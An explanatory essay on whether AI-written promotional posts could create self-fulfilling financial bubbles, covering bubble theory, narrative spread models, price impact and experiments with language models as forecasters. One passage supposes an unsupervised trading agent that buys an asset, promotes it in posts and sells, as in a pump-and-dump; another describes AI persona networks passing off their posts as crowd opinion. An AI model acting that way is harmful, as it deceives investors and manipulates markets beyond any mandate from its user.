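# Can AI-generated narratives create self-fulfilling financial bubbles?

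## Bubbles, self-fulfilling beliefs and AI-written financial posts

In a financial bubble, an asset's price stays above its fundamental value because buyers expect to resell at a higher price. *Bubbles* (Brunnermeier, 2008) lists famous cases from the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s to internet shares, which fell by more than 75 per cent between March and the end of 2000. People have long pushed up prices by promoting assets. Language models, the text-writing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write some of this promotion, and some social-media accounts publish their output without a person approving each post. Such accounts might spread a story that leads people or other machines to buy an asset. The buying could push the price far above the asset's value, and the rise would seem to confirm the story. Whether the shares of AI companies are themselves in a bubble is a separate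 question.

### Price and worth

An asset's fundamental value is the total income investors expect it to pay, discounted to today. Discounting means counting later income for less, because money in hand could earn a return in the meantime. If investors can earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, a share that will pay $5 a year forever is worth $100, because $100 invested elsewhere would also pay $5 a year.

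Suppose the share trades at $130. A buyer who plans to keep it earns $5 a year, which is under 4 per cent, and has overpaid. A buyer who plans to sell after a year can still earn the full 5 per cent, or $6.50, but only if someone then pays $131.50, adding a $1.50 gain to the $5 dividend. The excess over fundamental value has to grow by 5 per cent, from $30 to $31.50, and by another 5 per cent the year after. Brunnermeier derives that when all investors are rational and equally informed, the excess must grow on average at the return they require.

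A mistake could also produce the $130 price. If investors wrongly expected a dividend of $6.50 a year, they would value the share at $130 without counting on a later buyer. A false story about a company's earnings can therefore push a price too high without starting a bubble.

Economists do not all use the word this way, and *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025) documents many definitions. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger defined a bubble as a rapid and unsustainable rise that eventually implodes, which is probably closer to everyday speech. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, shows the problem with this definition. It uses a count of 40 booms in which the shares of a US industry more than doubled within two years. Prices fell by at least 40 per cent in the following two years after 21 of these booms, but kept rising after the other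 19, by an average of 46 per cent over two years. A boom alone is therefore poor evidence of a coming crash. Shiller (2014) argues in *Speculative Asset Prices* that a bubble also does not have to end in a sudden burst.

It is hard to compare an asset's price with its fundamental value because nobody can observe that value directly. The Chicago article gives the example of a house, whose value depends on rents 20, 50 or 100 years away. A young company with no profits has a wide range of defensible values, so it is hard to prove that its price is too high. Meme coins, which are crypto tokens built on a joke or internet theme, are easier to classify. They pay no income, so their fundamental value is zero, and any lasting price that buyers pay in the hope of resale is a bubble by definition. The GOAT token, which an AI account promoted, can therefore be called a bubble without any investigation,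 but it would take a lot of work to find out whether the account's posts caused its price.

### Beliefs that come true because people act on them

A self-fulfilling belief causes people to act in ways that make it come true. The sociologist Robert K. Merton illustrated this with an invented bank in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The Last National Bank is solvent in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is not. Some depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton adds that people who make such predictions later cite the outcome as proof that they were right all along.

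Share prices work partly in the same way. "This share will rise" can come true because those who believe it buy. But a post predicting a rise usually also gives a reason, for example that the company is about to win a large contract. Buying the shares doesn't help the company win the contract, yet once the price has gone up, readers may take the rise as evidence for the reason. Merton also mentions an opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the prediction fails. A post that traders recognise as a promotion could have this effect if they sell in response.

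Unlike Merton's depositors, who believe the rumour, buyers in a market may not need to believe anything about the asset. Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which entrants choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores personal taste and guesses what the others will pick, knowing that they are guessing too. Similarly, Keynes argued, it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you think is worth 30 if you expect the market to value it at 20 in three months. By the same reasoning, it makes sense to pay $130 for the $100 share if the market will soon pay $140.

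Showing that an AI wrote a post, or that its story is false, may not stop traders from buying if each thinks enough others will keep buying. Keynes compared this kind of speculation to musical chairs, which people enjoy playing even though they all know some will end up without a seat.

### Stories, attention and small investors

The narratives that matter for prices are simple, repeatable stories about why an asset's price will move. Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, defines narratives more broadly and stresses that people pass them on because they stir other people's feelings or seem to serve the teller's interest. His earlier work on speculative prices describes a bubble as a loop in which news of a price increase excites investors, the excitement spreads from person to person, people repeat stories that might justify the increase, and a larger class of buyers comes in, partly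 out of envy.

In that loop, stories follow the price as well as lead it. Shiller acknowledged that he knew of no controlled experiment proving that changing narratives cause economic fluctuations, and that the outcomes could be causing the narratives. The same doubt applies when AI accounts post heavily about a soaring token, since their operators may have chosen the token because it was soaring.

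The most likely audience is retail investors, people trading with their own money. They traded a record $5.4 trillion of shares and exchange-traded funds in 2025, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *People are getting fake news on their phones*. Attention affects their buying more than their selling. Barber and Odean (2008) found in *All That Glitters* that individual investors are net buyers of shares that are in the news, that trade in unusual volume or that have just had an extreme one-day return. They attribute this to buyers having thousands of shares to search through, while sellers mostly choose among the few they already own. Drawing attention to a share may therefore lead some investors to buy it even when the story about it is weak.

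The effect seems stronger among people who trade by phone. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, by Barber, Huang and colleagues, finds that users of Robinhood, a US trading app, engage in more attention-driven trading than other retail investors. When the app went down, trading fell disproportionately in high-attention shares, which suggests that Robinhood users had been doing much of the trading in those shares.

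Assets also differ in how strongly sentiment affects their prices. Baker and Wurgler (2006), in *Investor Sentiment and the Cross‐Section of Stock Returns*, predicted that waves of optimism and pessimism would most affect shares that are hard to value and hard for professionals to trade against. The later returns of small, young, volatile and unprofitable companies fitted the prediction. An attention-sensitive asset has a price that depends strongly on how many small investors notice it, usually because it is hard to value, thinly traded or costly to bet against. A campaign too small to noticeably affect the share price of a large, profitable company might move the price of such an asset a long way.

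### A shock, a pump or a bubble

When a price jumps after a burst of posts, three different things may be happening, and the price charts can look identical for the first hour.

An apparent bubble may be a price shock, in which a false or startling report moves the price, traders check the report, and the move reverses within hours. Price records and the time of the correction are enough to identify this case.

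A price rise that follows AI-written posts may be a pump-and-dump, in which someone buys an asset, promotes it with false or misleading claims, and sells to people who believed them. The scheme requires a seller who knows the claims are false or misleading, which a price chart can't establish. Investigators have to find out who held the asset before the posts began, who sold during the rise, and what those sellers knew. The sellers' knowledge also bears on scienter, the guilty state of mind that securities fraud requires.

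The price rise may instead be a bubble. In that case, the price stays above fundamental value even after the original accounts stop posting or their owners sell, because the rise attracts new buyers who spread the story themselves. This is hard to check when the original account is automated. It can post indefinitely at little cost, and while it keeps posting, no one can observe whether the price would stay high without it.

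A dishonest promoter's pump becomes a bubble if people keep buying after the promoter has sold. A bubble can also begin among people who believe what they post, like many of those who pushed up the shares of the video-game retailer GameStop in January 2021.

Some price rises fit none of the three. Barber and colleagues report that the shares Robinhood users bought most heavily on a given day lost an average of 4.7 per cent over the next 20 days, after adjusting for expected returns. That reversal takes weeks and requires no dishonest seller. It resembles a slow shock more than a bubble, because the early buying did not attract enough further buying to sustain the price. A rise that fades within a month is weak evidence of a bubble, even if AI accounts promoted it.

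### How much of the work the AI does

An AI account is a social-media account where a language model writes the posts, with or without a person approving them.

AI is least involved when a person uses it to help draft a post. The model suggests or polishes the words, and the person reads them and decides whether to publish. Someone also sets up an automated account and chooses its subject, but it then publishes the model's posts without anyone checking them first.

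A coordinated network consists of many such accounts working together. Older networks of fake accounts repeated one script, which made them fairly easy to recognise. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* describes a newer kind, with thousands of distinct personas that adapt their story in response to feedback. The paper is about politics, but the danger also applies to Keynes's competition. A trader trying to predict average opinion looks at what the crowd is saying, and this kind of network can pass off its own posts as the crowd's opinion.

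At the highest degree, an autonomous agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps, both posts and trades. Consumers can already use agents that trade. Robinhood (2026) announced in May that customers could connect their own AI agents to a dedicated account, and warned that an agent may place orders without the customer's direct input. The service began with shares only, with crypto to follow. By late September, Robinhood was rolling out agents to millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026). Neither announcement concerns agents that promote what they buy. However, Robinhood states that it does not supervise or monitor the outside agents its customers connect, and one of those could also run a social-media account. It could then buy an asset, promote it in posts and sell it, as in a pump-and-dump, without a person having chosen that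 plan.

### The chain from post to bubble

The claim that AI-written stories can create a self-fulfilling bubble depends on a series of steps, any of which can fail. AI accounts produce posts, and investors see them, believe them and trade on them. The trading then moves the price, and the price rise brings new posts and new buyers.

| Link | Evidence that it held | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
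| Produced | Posts that a model demonstrably wrote | The model refuses, or the platform closes the account |
| Seen | Views by real investors | Most of the audience is other bots |
| Believed | Readers expect a rise, or expect others to buy | Readers recognise a promotion |
| Traded on | Purchases by people who saw the posts | Readers repost and do not buy |
| Moves the price | A rise that similar assets did not share | The buying is small beside normal trading, or larger holders sell into it |
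| Brings new posts and buyers | Newcomers who cite the rise itself | Early buyers sell and nobody replaces them |

AI most clearly lowers the cost of producing posts, but we can infer little about the other five links in the chain from evidence about that one alone. If, for illustration, each of those five held half the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 3 per cent of the time. The links are not really independent, because a price that has begun to rise makes the next post more visible and more believable. A campaign that has moved the price is therefore much more dangerous than one that has only filled a feed with posts.

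Trading agents could also remove people from the steps between a post and a trade. One of Robinhood's examples is an agent that watches an industry for new companies and analysts' upgrades, then shifts money towards the strongest opportunities. If an agent like that takes social-media posts as an input, one program handles reading a post, treating it as true and trading on it, with no person in between who might doubt it.

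UCLA Anderson Review's *The Mechanics of How Social Media Turbocharges Asset Bubbles* describes a model by the economist Thomas Ash in which rival stories about an asset compete for listeners. When fitted to Twitter posts about GameStop, the model reproduced the general timing of the peak and the crash, but not the size of the fall. When traditional news was the only source of stories, the model's bubbles formed more slowly and ended less dramatically. Ash also found that clusters of distinct but similar stories tended to reduce the potential for a crash, which would favour a network posting many variants of one story over a single account repeating it. However, the GameStop posts date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

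## How a story can raise a price and keep it high

Ash's model of GameStop starts with rival stories and works towards a price. The standard theory of bubbles starts with an equation for the price instead, and it needs no particular story because buyers' expectations alone can make the price rise.

### The rational bubble

Take an asset that pays a dividend of $3 every period, when investors can earn 5 per cent elsewhere. Buyers will pay the discounted value of the next dividend plus the price at which they expect to sell:

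p(t) = (3 + expected p(t+1)) ÷ 1.05

A constant price of $60 satisfies this, because 63 ÷ 1.05 = 60, and $60 is the asset's fundamental value. Other prices satisfy it too. Write the price as 60 + b(t), where b(t) is the bubble, and put that into both sides. The left side becomes 60 + b(t), and the right side becomes 60 + b(t+1) ÷ 1.05. They match only if b(t+1) = 1.05 × b(t), so the bubble has to grow at the interest rate, like the excess in the price of the $130 share. For any interest rate r and any starting bubble c,

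p(t) = fundamental value + c(1 + r)^t

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), which placed language models in a market with this equation, notes that c can be any positive number. If c is $6, the asset starts at $66 and must rise to $66.30 in the next period. After 50 periods the bubble is $68.80, more than half of the price.

Nothing about the asset determines c. If everyone expects a price of $66.30 next period, $66 is a fair price today. A starting price of $80 or $200 would also be fair if everyone expected later prices to follow the matching path. The belief that sustains this kind of bubble is therefore self-fulfilling in the strict sense.

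Real bubbles burst, and the economists Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson added that possibility to the model in 1982. Suppose the bubble has a 10 per cent chance of vanishing each period. Buyers still need an average return of 5 per cent, so the bubble has to grow faster while it survives. The condition becomes 0.9 × b(t+1) = 1.05 × b(t), or growth of about 16.7 per cent a period. The $6 bubble grows to $7, then to $8.17. It has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, by which time it would be worth $28.

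*Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains that the chance of collapse could depend on the bubble's age, its size or news. If buyers think the chance is 20 per cent, the bubble must grow by 31 per cent in each period it survives to keep them. If confident posts persuade them that the chance is only 5 per cent, growth of 10.5 per cent is enough. Posts could therefore help to sustain a bubble without making any claim about the asset, by reassuring holders that the bubble will not collapse soon.

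The equation is less useful for explaining how a bubble starts. A bubble in a share can never be negative, because a negative bubble would grow until the price fell below zero, which is impossible for a share. If the bubble is zero today, its average size next period must also be zero, and since it can't be negative, it must be zero in every case. Fully rational traders therefore can't start a bubble in a share that already trades at its fundamental value. A new crypto token could have a bubble from its first sale, but a campaign to inflate the price of an existing share needs at least some mistaken buyers.

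### Why informed traders should prevent it

Many assets have a known last day. Nobody would pay extra for one on that day, because there is no later buyer. Traders who know this would not pay extra the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, including today. A ceiling on the price has the same effect. Saxena and colleagues' market rejected forecasts above 1,000, which the $6 bubble would reach after about 104 periods. Once rational traders learn of the ceiling, $60 immediately becomes the only price they can all justify.

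Shares have no end date, but Tirole's *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (1982) also rules out bubbles in them if a fixed group of traders all plan ahead. To profit from a bubble, a trader must sell out at some point. The whole group can't do so, because each sale needs a buyer from within it. At least one trader's plan must therefore fail, and traders who foresee this will not pay more than fundamental value. Bubbles can occur in Tirole's analysis only if traders look no further than the next period's price.

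Tirole illustrates a related argument with a seminar speaker who states a proposition and offers to bet on it. Listeners who know nothing about the subject decline because the speaker has studied it. The speaker realises that only someone with a counterexample would accept, and withdraws the offer. A reader who sees an account promoting a token can reason the same way about whoever is selling it.

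Tirole's result on bets fails if some traders enjoy risk, start with different opinions that shared information doesn't reconcile, or need the asset as insurance. It also fails if some traders are irrational or buy at any price. The people AI accounts persuade to buy would probably include some with firm prior opinions and some who ignore the price.

The assumption of a fixed group would also no longer hold if newcomers kept arriving, but their money would have to grow as fast as the bubble to sustain it. If the bubble grows at 5 per cent a year and the economy at 3 per cent, the bubble will eventually cost more than all the newcomers have.

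### Why the correction may not come

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed why better-informed traders may hold back from betting against irrational buyers. Noise traders trade on the mistaken belief that they have special information, and anyone who bets against them risks that they will become even more mistaken before the bet pays off. This risk weakens Milton Friedman's earlier argument that speculators who push prices away from fundamental value must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose money to better-informed traders and drop out.

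Their model has two assets with the same certain dividend. One always costs 1. The other would also cost 1 if everyone were rational, but noise traders misjudge its next price. If m is the share of investors who are noise traders, x is their overestimate today and x* is their usual overestimate, then

price = 1 + m(x − x*) ÷ (1 + r) + m·x* ÷ r − a discount for risk

Suppose a fifth of investors overestimate the next price by 0.25, and r is 5 per cent. Ignoring the discount, a mistake that lasts one period and is zero on average adds 0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 1.05 to the price, or just under 5 per cent. If they make the same mistake every period, it adds 0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05, or 1, which doubles the price. The persistent mistake has 21 times the effect because today's buyers can count on selling to people who will make the same mistake. An AI account that posts every day for a year could therefore affect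 the price more by sustaining a mistake than by making any one claim.

De Long and colleagues similarly argue that noise traders pose little risk to a professional who can wait for their mistaken belief to fade. The risk seriously deters professionals from trading against them when the belief lasts about as long as the professionals can wait, or longer. Fund managers whose clients judge them every quarter can't wait long.

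Noise traders can also survive in the market. Moderately optimistic ones can earn higher average returns than rational investors because they hold more of the risky asset. De Long and colleagues then extend their model so that some new investors copy whichever group has recently earned more. In the simplest version, noise traders multiply if their share of the market starts above a certain level and nearly disappear if it starts below it. When newcomers consider risk as well as returns, noise traders' influence always shrinks.

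The model requires a mistake about the market as a whole, because if people make unrelated mistakes about many small assets, professionals can spread their bets across them and correct the prices. It therefore fits a wave of enthusiasm for all crypto tokens better than a campaign for one small company. In the model, high prices also last only as long as the mistaken beliefs do, and the risk discount can even pull the price below fundamental value.

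In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that professionals together have enough money to end the bubble whenever they like, dropping the assumption that they are too weak or too timid to do so. The professionals notice the overpricing one after another, and none of them knows whether others noticed earlier. The price collapses only when a large enough fraction of them has sold. Each wants to sell just before that moment, because staying in the market until then earns more than holding cash.

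Professionals decide when to sell by comparing the chance of a burst with the reward for staying. Suppose the price is rising at 25 per cent a year, interest is 5 per cent, and the bubble makes up 40 per cent of the price. Staying in the market for another month earns about 1.7 per cent more than cash, and a burst would cost 40 per cent. Staying is worthwhile as long as the chance of a burst that month is below 1.7 ÷ 40, or about 4 per cent. When professionals notice the bubble at widely different times, they all stay invested for so long that their selling never ends it. The bubble lasts until it reaches its maximum size, even though every professional has known about it for some time.

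Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, kept internet shares that he knew were overvalued. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote him as saying, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He resigned in April 2000. The Tiger fund, which had refused to buy such shares, had already closed because its returns lagged.

In this model, public news can cause a crash out of proportion to what it reveals, because traders all respond by selling at the same time. A newspaper report that bots are promoting a token might therefore end a bubble even if most professional holders already knew. Automated traders could also shorten a bubble. In the model, the bubble disappears as differences in what professionals know shrink to zero, and many trading agents that use the same language model to read the same feed might notice the overpricing together. The model takes the initial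 enthusiasm as given, so it explains why professionals don't correct an inflated price but not what inflated it, which might be a story.

Professionals who want to bet against a bubble have to sell short, which means borrowing the asset, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. In the collapsing bubble above, someone who sells short at $66 gains $6 on the price if the bubble bursts immediately. If the bubble lasts ten periods, the price will be about $88 and the short seller will have lost about $22. On average the bet earns nothing beyond interest, because the bubble grows just fast enough to compensate for the risk of collapse. Any fee for borrowing the asset makes it a losing bet on average, and the bet is impossible if nobody will lend the asset.

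When pessimists can't sell short, they can affect the price only by not buying. *Bubbles Talk* (Chen, Bredin and Potì, 2023) traces this idea to the economist Edward Miller and adds a second from Michael Harrison and David Kreps, that the right to resell has a value of its own. Suppose many investors would each pay $70 to hold a token forever, but each knows that next month's news will leave them thinking it is worth either $60 or $80, with equal probability. They trust their own reading of the news, and another group will read it independently. A holder can then keep the token or sell it to the other group if they value it more. The higher of the two valuations will be $80 three times in four and $60 otherwise, which averages $75. Ignoring interest for the month, everyone should therefore be willing to pay $75 now, even though nobody would pay more than $70 to hold the token forever.

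By this reasoning, a story that divides opinion can raise a price as effectively as one that convinces everybody. But studies cited by Chen and colleagues find that disagreement among investors tends to precede low returns, which they consider hard to reconcile with a growing bubble. The pattern would be consistent with a price that was already too high.

### How a story finds believers

These models leave open how many people come to believe a story. Shiller borrows the answer from a 1927 model of disease by Kermack and McKendrick. It divides a population into S, the share who have not yet caught the story, I, the share who believe it and pass it on, and Z, the share who have lost interest. If k is the rate at which a believer convinces others and q is the rate at which believers lose interest, then

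- change in S = −k × S × I
- change in I = k × S × I − q × I
- change in Z = q × I

At the start almost everyone is in S, so each believer convinces about k ÷ q others before losing interest. This ratio is the reproduction number, R. A believer who convinces one person every ten days and loses interest after eight days on average has an R of 0.8. If interest lasts twelve days, R is 1.2.

Suppose AI accounts directly convince 1,000 people in a population of 10 million. If R is 0.8, those people convince 800 others, who convince 640, and so on until the story dies out. *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Harvard Business Review, 2007) gives the total as roughly the number of initial believers divided by 1 − R, which here is 1,000 ÷ 0.2, or 5,000 people. If R is 1.2, the number of believers grows until too few people who haven't heard the story remain to sustain its spread. The final share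 of believers, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz), which gives about 31 per cent, or 3.1 million people.

More posts alone are not enough to close this gap. With R at 0.8, doubling the number of initial believers doubles the total, but the story still dies out. To reach 3.1 million people without raising R, the accounts would have to convince about 1.2 million of them directly. A small increase in R has a much larger effect. At 0.9, the same 1,000 people produce 10,000 believers, and at 0.95 they produce 20,000. MediaPost's *Pure Viral Marketing a Pipe Dream* quotes the sociologist Duncan Watts making this point to advertisers. He urged them to combine large initial audiences with tools that make sharing easy.

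AI could raise R by searching for better stories. Shiller observes that people who invent stories for profit may fail many times before one catches on. A language model can write a thousand versions of a story in an afternoon, and its operator can keep the few that people repeat. If chance determines how long each believer spreads a story and how many people they convince, a story with an R of 1.2 that starts with one person catches on only about one time in six. With 20 initial believers, it catches on about 97 per cent of the time. Posting a story widely at low cost therefore helps most when people already want to pass it on.

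Automated accounts can also keep posting long after human believers would have lost interest. Suppose the accounts directly convince 100 new people every day, R is 0.8 and people stay interested for eight days. The number of believers settles at about 4,000 and stays there as long as the posts continue. If the accounts stop, the number of believers halves in four weeks.

R has rarely been measured for financial stories. *An Epidemiological Model of Stock Investors*, an online notebook, lists four pairs of rates that Shiller and his co-author John Pound estimated for stock investors. Dividing one rate in each pair by the other gives reproduction numbers between about 2 and 11, with interest lasting from three to nine months. These numbers probably describe stories that had already spread, because if they held for every share tip, nearly all tips would spread widely through the market. Social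 media may make people believe stories sooner and forget them sooner, in which case the same number of people would believe a story over a shorter time.

Chen and colleagues looked for traces of such stories in financial news, measuring how many there were, how positive they sounded and how much they concentrated on one topic. Most of these measures helped predict statistical signs of a bubble beyond what ordinary financial and economic data could. The researchers did not try to establish that the stories caused the bubbles.

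### From belief to price

People who believe a story affect the price only when they buy, and the effect depends on how much money they bring and how readily others sell to them. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that moving $1 from bonds into US shares raises the stock market's total value by about $5, with a range of $3 to $8. Most earlier models implied an effect about 100 times smaller. The effect is large partly because many large funds must keep a fixed percentage of their money in shares, so few of them will sell when prices rise.

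This figure is for the whole market. For a single company, sellers can move into similar shares, and the effect is smaller. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, puts the lasting effect of $1 of purchases at about $1 of company value, and more for volatile shares. The short-run effect follows a different rule:

price change ≈ 0.5 × volatility × √(amount bought ÷ amount traded)

where volatility is the usual size of price movements over the period of buying, and 0.5 is the value for US shares. Researchers have found the same square-root pattern in options and Bitcoin. Most of this short-run effect fades after the buying stops.

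Suppose a company is worth $200 million, $1 million of its shares trade each day, and its share price typically moves 5 per cent in a day. The 5,000 believers from the example above each buy $200 of shares over ten trading days, spending $1 million in total, a tenth of the $10 million traded in that time. Volatility over ten days is about 16 per cent, so the price rises by 0.5 × 16 × √0.1, or about 2.5 per cent. Because $1 million is 0.5 per cent of the company's value, the lasting rise is only about 0.5 per cent, which few investors would notice.

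The story with an R of 1.2 has 3.1 million believers. If one in twenty buys $200 of shares, they spend $31 million in total, and the lasting rise in the price is about 16 per cent. The rise would be larger for an unusually volatile share, and it would reverse when the buyers sold.

Small investors have moved the share prices of small companies by more than this. Van der Beck and Jaunin (2021), in *The Equity Market Implications of the Retail Investment Boom*, estimate that without the surge in retail trading in 2020, the total value of the smallest fifth of US shares would have been over 30 per cent lower. Their estimate covers all retail buying, whatever prompted it, so it indicates how much a large crowd can raise prices once it has decided to buy.

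Purchases can move a price even when they are not based on any information about the asset. In an experiment in 2010 and 2011, Bouchaud's firm, the investment manager CFM, made random trades, and their short-term effect on prices was indistinguishable from that of its normal trades. Bouchaud adds that if other traders take the new price as correct and adjust what they are willing to pay, what looks like the market discovering information may be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

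Whether the price then keeps rising depends on how buyers respond. Suppose a first wave of purchases raises the price by 1 per cent, and every 1 per cent rise attracts new purchases worth 0.5 per cent of the company's value. If $1 of purchases adds $1 to that value, the next rises are 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on, and the total approaches 2 per cent. If the share is more volatile and $1 of purchases adds $2, each rise produces another just as large and the price keeps rising. The ratio of each rise to the one before therefore has a threshold of 1, as R does. An attention-sensitive asset is closer to that threshold because a rise attracts more buyers and each purchase moves the price further.

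### When a high price makes the company worth more

A company can turn a high share price into cash by selling new shares, as the cinema chain AMC and GameStop did in 2021. Suppose the $200 million company has 20 million shares, worth $10 each, and a story lifts the price to $20. The company sells 5 million new shares at that price and raises $100 million. It is now worth $300 million, or $12 for each of its 25 million shares. The story has made the company more valuable, and people who bought early at $11 paid less than the shares are now worth.

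This gain comes from the new buyers, who paid $20 for shares worth $12. They lost a total of $40 million, the same amount the existing shareholders gained. However many shares the company sells at $20, each share will be worth between $10 and $20, so raising money can narrow the gap between value and price but never close it. To justify the $20 price, the company would need to do something with the money that is worth more than it costs, such as avoiding a bankruptcy that would have destroyed a sound business. Buyers must also absorb the new shares, and a large sale can end the price rise that made it possible. A meme coin can't justify its price this way because it has no business in which to invest the proceeds.

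### Why false advice wears out

Insiders, journalists and financial gurus can mislead the public repeatedly, according to Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992). They lose some credibility with each false statement, but honest forecasters are often wrong too, so the public can't be sure whether a failed tip was a lie or a mistake. *Stock-Price Manipulation* (1992), by Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale, distinguished manipulation by false information from manipulation by trading alone, and showed that trading alone can be profitable when other investors think the buyer may know something.

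This uncertainty protects a liar. For example, a reader might start out thinking an account is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. If an honest account's tips fail 30 per cent of the time and a dishonest one's 60 per cent, then after five failures in a row the reader should put the chance that the account is honest at 3 per cent. In a more erratic market, where those rates are 45 and 55 per cent, the chance is still 27 per cent after the same five failures. Crypto tokens and small, unprofitable companies are closer to the second case.

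AI accounts weaken this protection because when readers stop trusting one, its operator can easily open another with no record of failure. Readers may respond by distrusting every account they don't know, which would hurt honest newcomers as well as promoters. A tip that moves the price also looks correct for a while, so the account that posted it gains credibility until the price falls.

Posting more can still make a story reach fewer people. Suppose an operator publishes ten times as many posts, and readers become half as likely to believe the story, even when they hear it from other people. The accounts now convince 5,000 people directly instead of 1,000, but R falls from 1.2 to 0.6. The story reaches about 12,500 people before it dies out, whereas the smaller campaign would have reached 3.1 million. Repetition could lower R even if nobody suspects a bot. In a 1960s variant of the epidemic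 model, people stop passing on a story once they keep meeting others who have already heard it.

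## Experiments with AI traders in simulated markets

Theories of bubbles have to assume how traders form their expectations, but researchers can observe this in experiments. They set an asset's fundamental value, let language models forecast or trade, and compare the price with that value. Researchers have used such markets to test whether AI traders form bubbles on their own, whether a trading program learns to promote what it trades, and whether AI traders act on false news.

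### Bubbles without any posts

In April 2026, Saxena and colleagues built a market that repeats a 2008 experiment by the economist Cars Hommes and others, who used human participants. Six forecasters each advise an imaginary pension fund and predict the price of one asset for 50 periods. Their average prediction sets the price through the equation given earlier, with a dividend of $3, interest of 5 per cent and a fundamental value of $60. The forecasters know the dividend and the interest rate, so they could work out the fundamental value. They don't know the equation, how many other forecasters there are or what the others predict, and they cannot communicate. They earn points only for accuracy, and none in a period when their prediction is off by more than $7.

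High forecasts only partly fulfil themselves in this market. An average prediction of $102 produces a price of $100, and the price reaches $110 only if the average prediction is $112.50. A price above the fundamental value of $60 therefore falls back unless the forecasters keep expecting large enough increases. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above $300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. They tested 15 language models, with six copies of one model in each market.

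| Forecasters | Markets run | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2008) | 6 | 5 | $790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 6 | $913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think (Ai2) | 17 | 17 | $954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 20 | 20 | $919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 6 | 6 | $810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
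| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 15 | 6 | $428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Ten other models | 124 | 0 | $60 to $95 | – | – |

Whether a bubble formed depended almost entirely on the model. Every model except Qwen3-32B produced bubbles in all of its markets or in none. Most of the AI bubbles formed about twice as fast as the human ones and took longer to deflate. In most of them, the price's excess over $60 grew faster than the 5 per cent per period of a rational bubble, which means the models were extrapolating the rise. o3 was the exception, with only one of its six bubbles demonstrably growing that fast.

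Among the ten models that formed no bubble, Gemini-3-Flash predicted exactly $60 every time, and Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5 Mini stayed at or very near $60. The other seven made systematic errors that never built up into a bubble. However, the $300 threshold is high, so GPT-4o Mini's markets count as bubble-free even though their prices averaged 26 per cent above fundamental value.

Saxena and colleagues think bubbles form only when a model has middling ability and tends to make bold forecasts. A weak model cannot project an accelerating trend, and a strong one calculates $60 and forecasts that price. They tested part of this explanation by switching off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, and its bubbles disappeared.

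When asked to identify the experiment from its instructions, o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could name it and its main result, although none could state how high the human bubbles had gone. A model whose training data describes people producing bubbles in this market may predict one for that reason, so o3's results are weak evidence of what it would do in an unfamiliar market. Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results overall and showed no sign of recognising the experiment.

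### When different models share a market

Real markets will contain many models, so Saxena and colleagues also ran 50 markets with six different models, changing only the random numbers between runs. Two of the six, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, had always formed bubbles in markets where every trader used the same model, and the other four never had. Bubbles appeared in 26 of the mixed markets. In six of those 26, the first 25 periods were fairly calm.

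If the strongest models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, had kept predicting $60, the two bubble-prone forecasters out of six could not have pushed the price much above $650. It went well beyond that. To see what the strongest models were doing, the researchers placed each of them in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both started by predicting $60, then switched to following the trend after earning little.

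GPT-5 Mini at first blended its estimate of value with the trend, then stopped using value altogether. Gemini-3-Flash predicted what the other forecasters would predict and set its own forecast accordingly, like a sensible entrant in Keynes's newspaper competition. It earned 536 points a period out of a possible 1,300, against 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Bubbles formed in all of these markets, but Gemini-3-Flash made them rise and collapse faster, while GPT-5 Mini slowed them down.

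This result casts doubt on the hope that better AI will correct prices, because models that could identify the fundamental value helped push the price away from it. However, the design exaggerates the pressure to follow the market. A forecaster who predicts $60 while the price is $500 earns nothing, whereas an investor who thinks $500 is far too high can decline to buy. The researchers also tested only one mixture of six models, and a different mixture might always produce bubbles or never produce them.

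### When the models buy and sell

In experiments where language models trade with one another, they have appeared less prone to bubbles than people. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used a classic design in which traders buy and sell an asset of known value. Human participants reliably produce bubbles and crashes in this design, but language models did not robustly reproduce the large bubbles, whether the market contained one model or several. Their strategies also varied less than people's do. Saxena and colleagues cite two more studies from 2025 with similar results. Matteo Muntoni found that older models formed fewer bubbles than people, and Ji Wang, Yongxin Xu and Leping Zhang found that newer reasoning models traded on fundamental value.

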